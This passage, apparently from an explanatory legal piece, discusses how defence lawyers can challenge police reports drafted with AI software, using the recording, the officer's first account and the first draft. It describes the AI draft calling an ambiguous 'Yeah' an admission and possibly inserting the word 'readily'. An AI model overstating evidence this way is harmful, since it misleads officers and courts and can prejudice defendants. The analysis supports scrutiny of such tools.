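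The draft and the report agree about the confession only because one came from the other. If the recording is missing, nobody can hear what Mark said, but Grant's first account still raises a doubt. Elena's statement would then matter a great deal, especially if she gave it before reading the report.

If only the first draft is missing, the lawyer can still show that Grant became more certain between his account and his report. But Grant could say the software added the word "readily", and nobody could prove otherwise. California's law would prevent this problem, and a department could also prevent it by turning on Axon's setting.

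Without Grant's first account, the lawyer can play the ambiguous "Yeah" and show that the AI called it an admission. Grant may reply that he saw Mark's face and had no doubt. But by the time of the trial, he may not know whether he was sure at that moment or became sure when he read the draft.

The rules of evidence make Grant's first account even more valuable. If he has forgotten the conversation and the prosecutor wants to read his report to the jury as recorded recollection, the words "I wasn't sure he was taking it in" are a good reason to argue that the report doesn't reflect what he knew. If he testifies that Mark clearly confessed, a federal jury could treat those words under the amended Rule 801 as evidence that Mark didn't, as well as a reason to doubt Grant. The lawyer will have them only if Grant dictates them before he opens the draft and the department keeps them.
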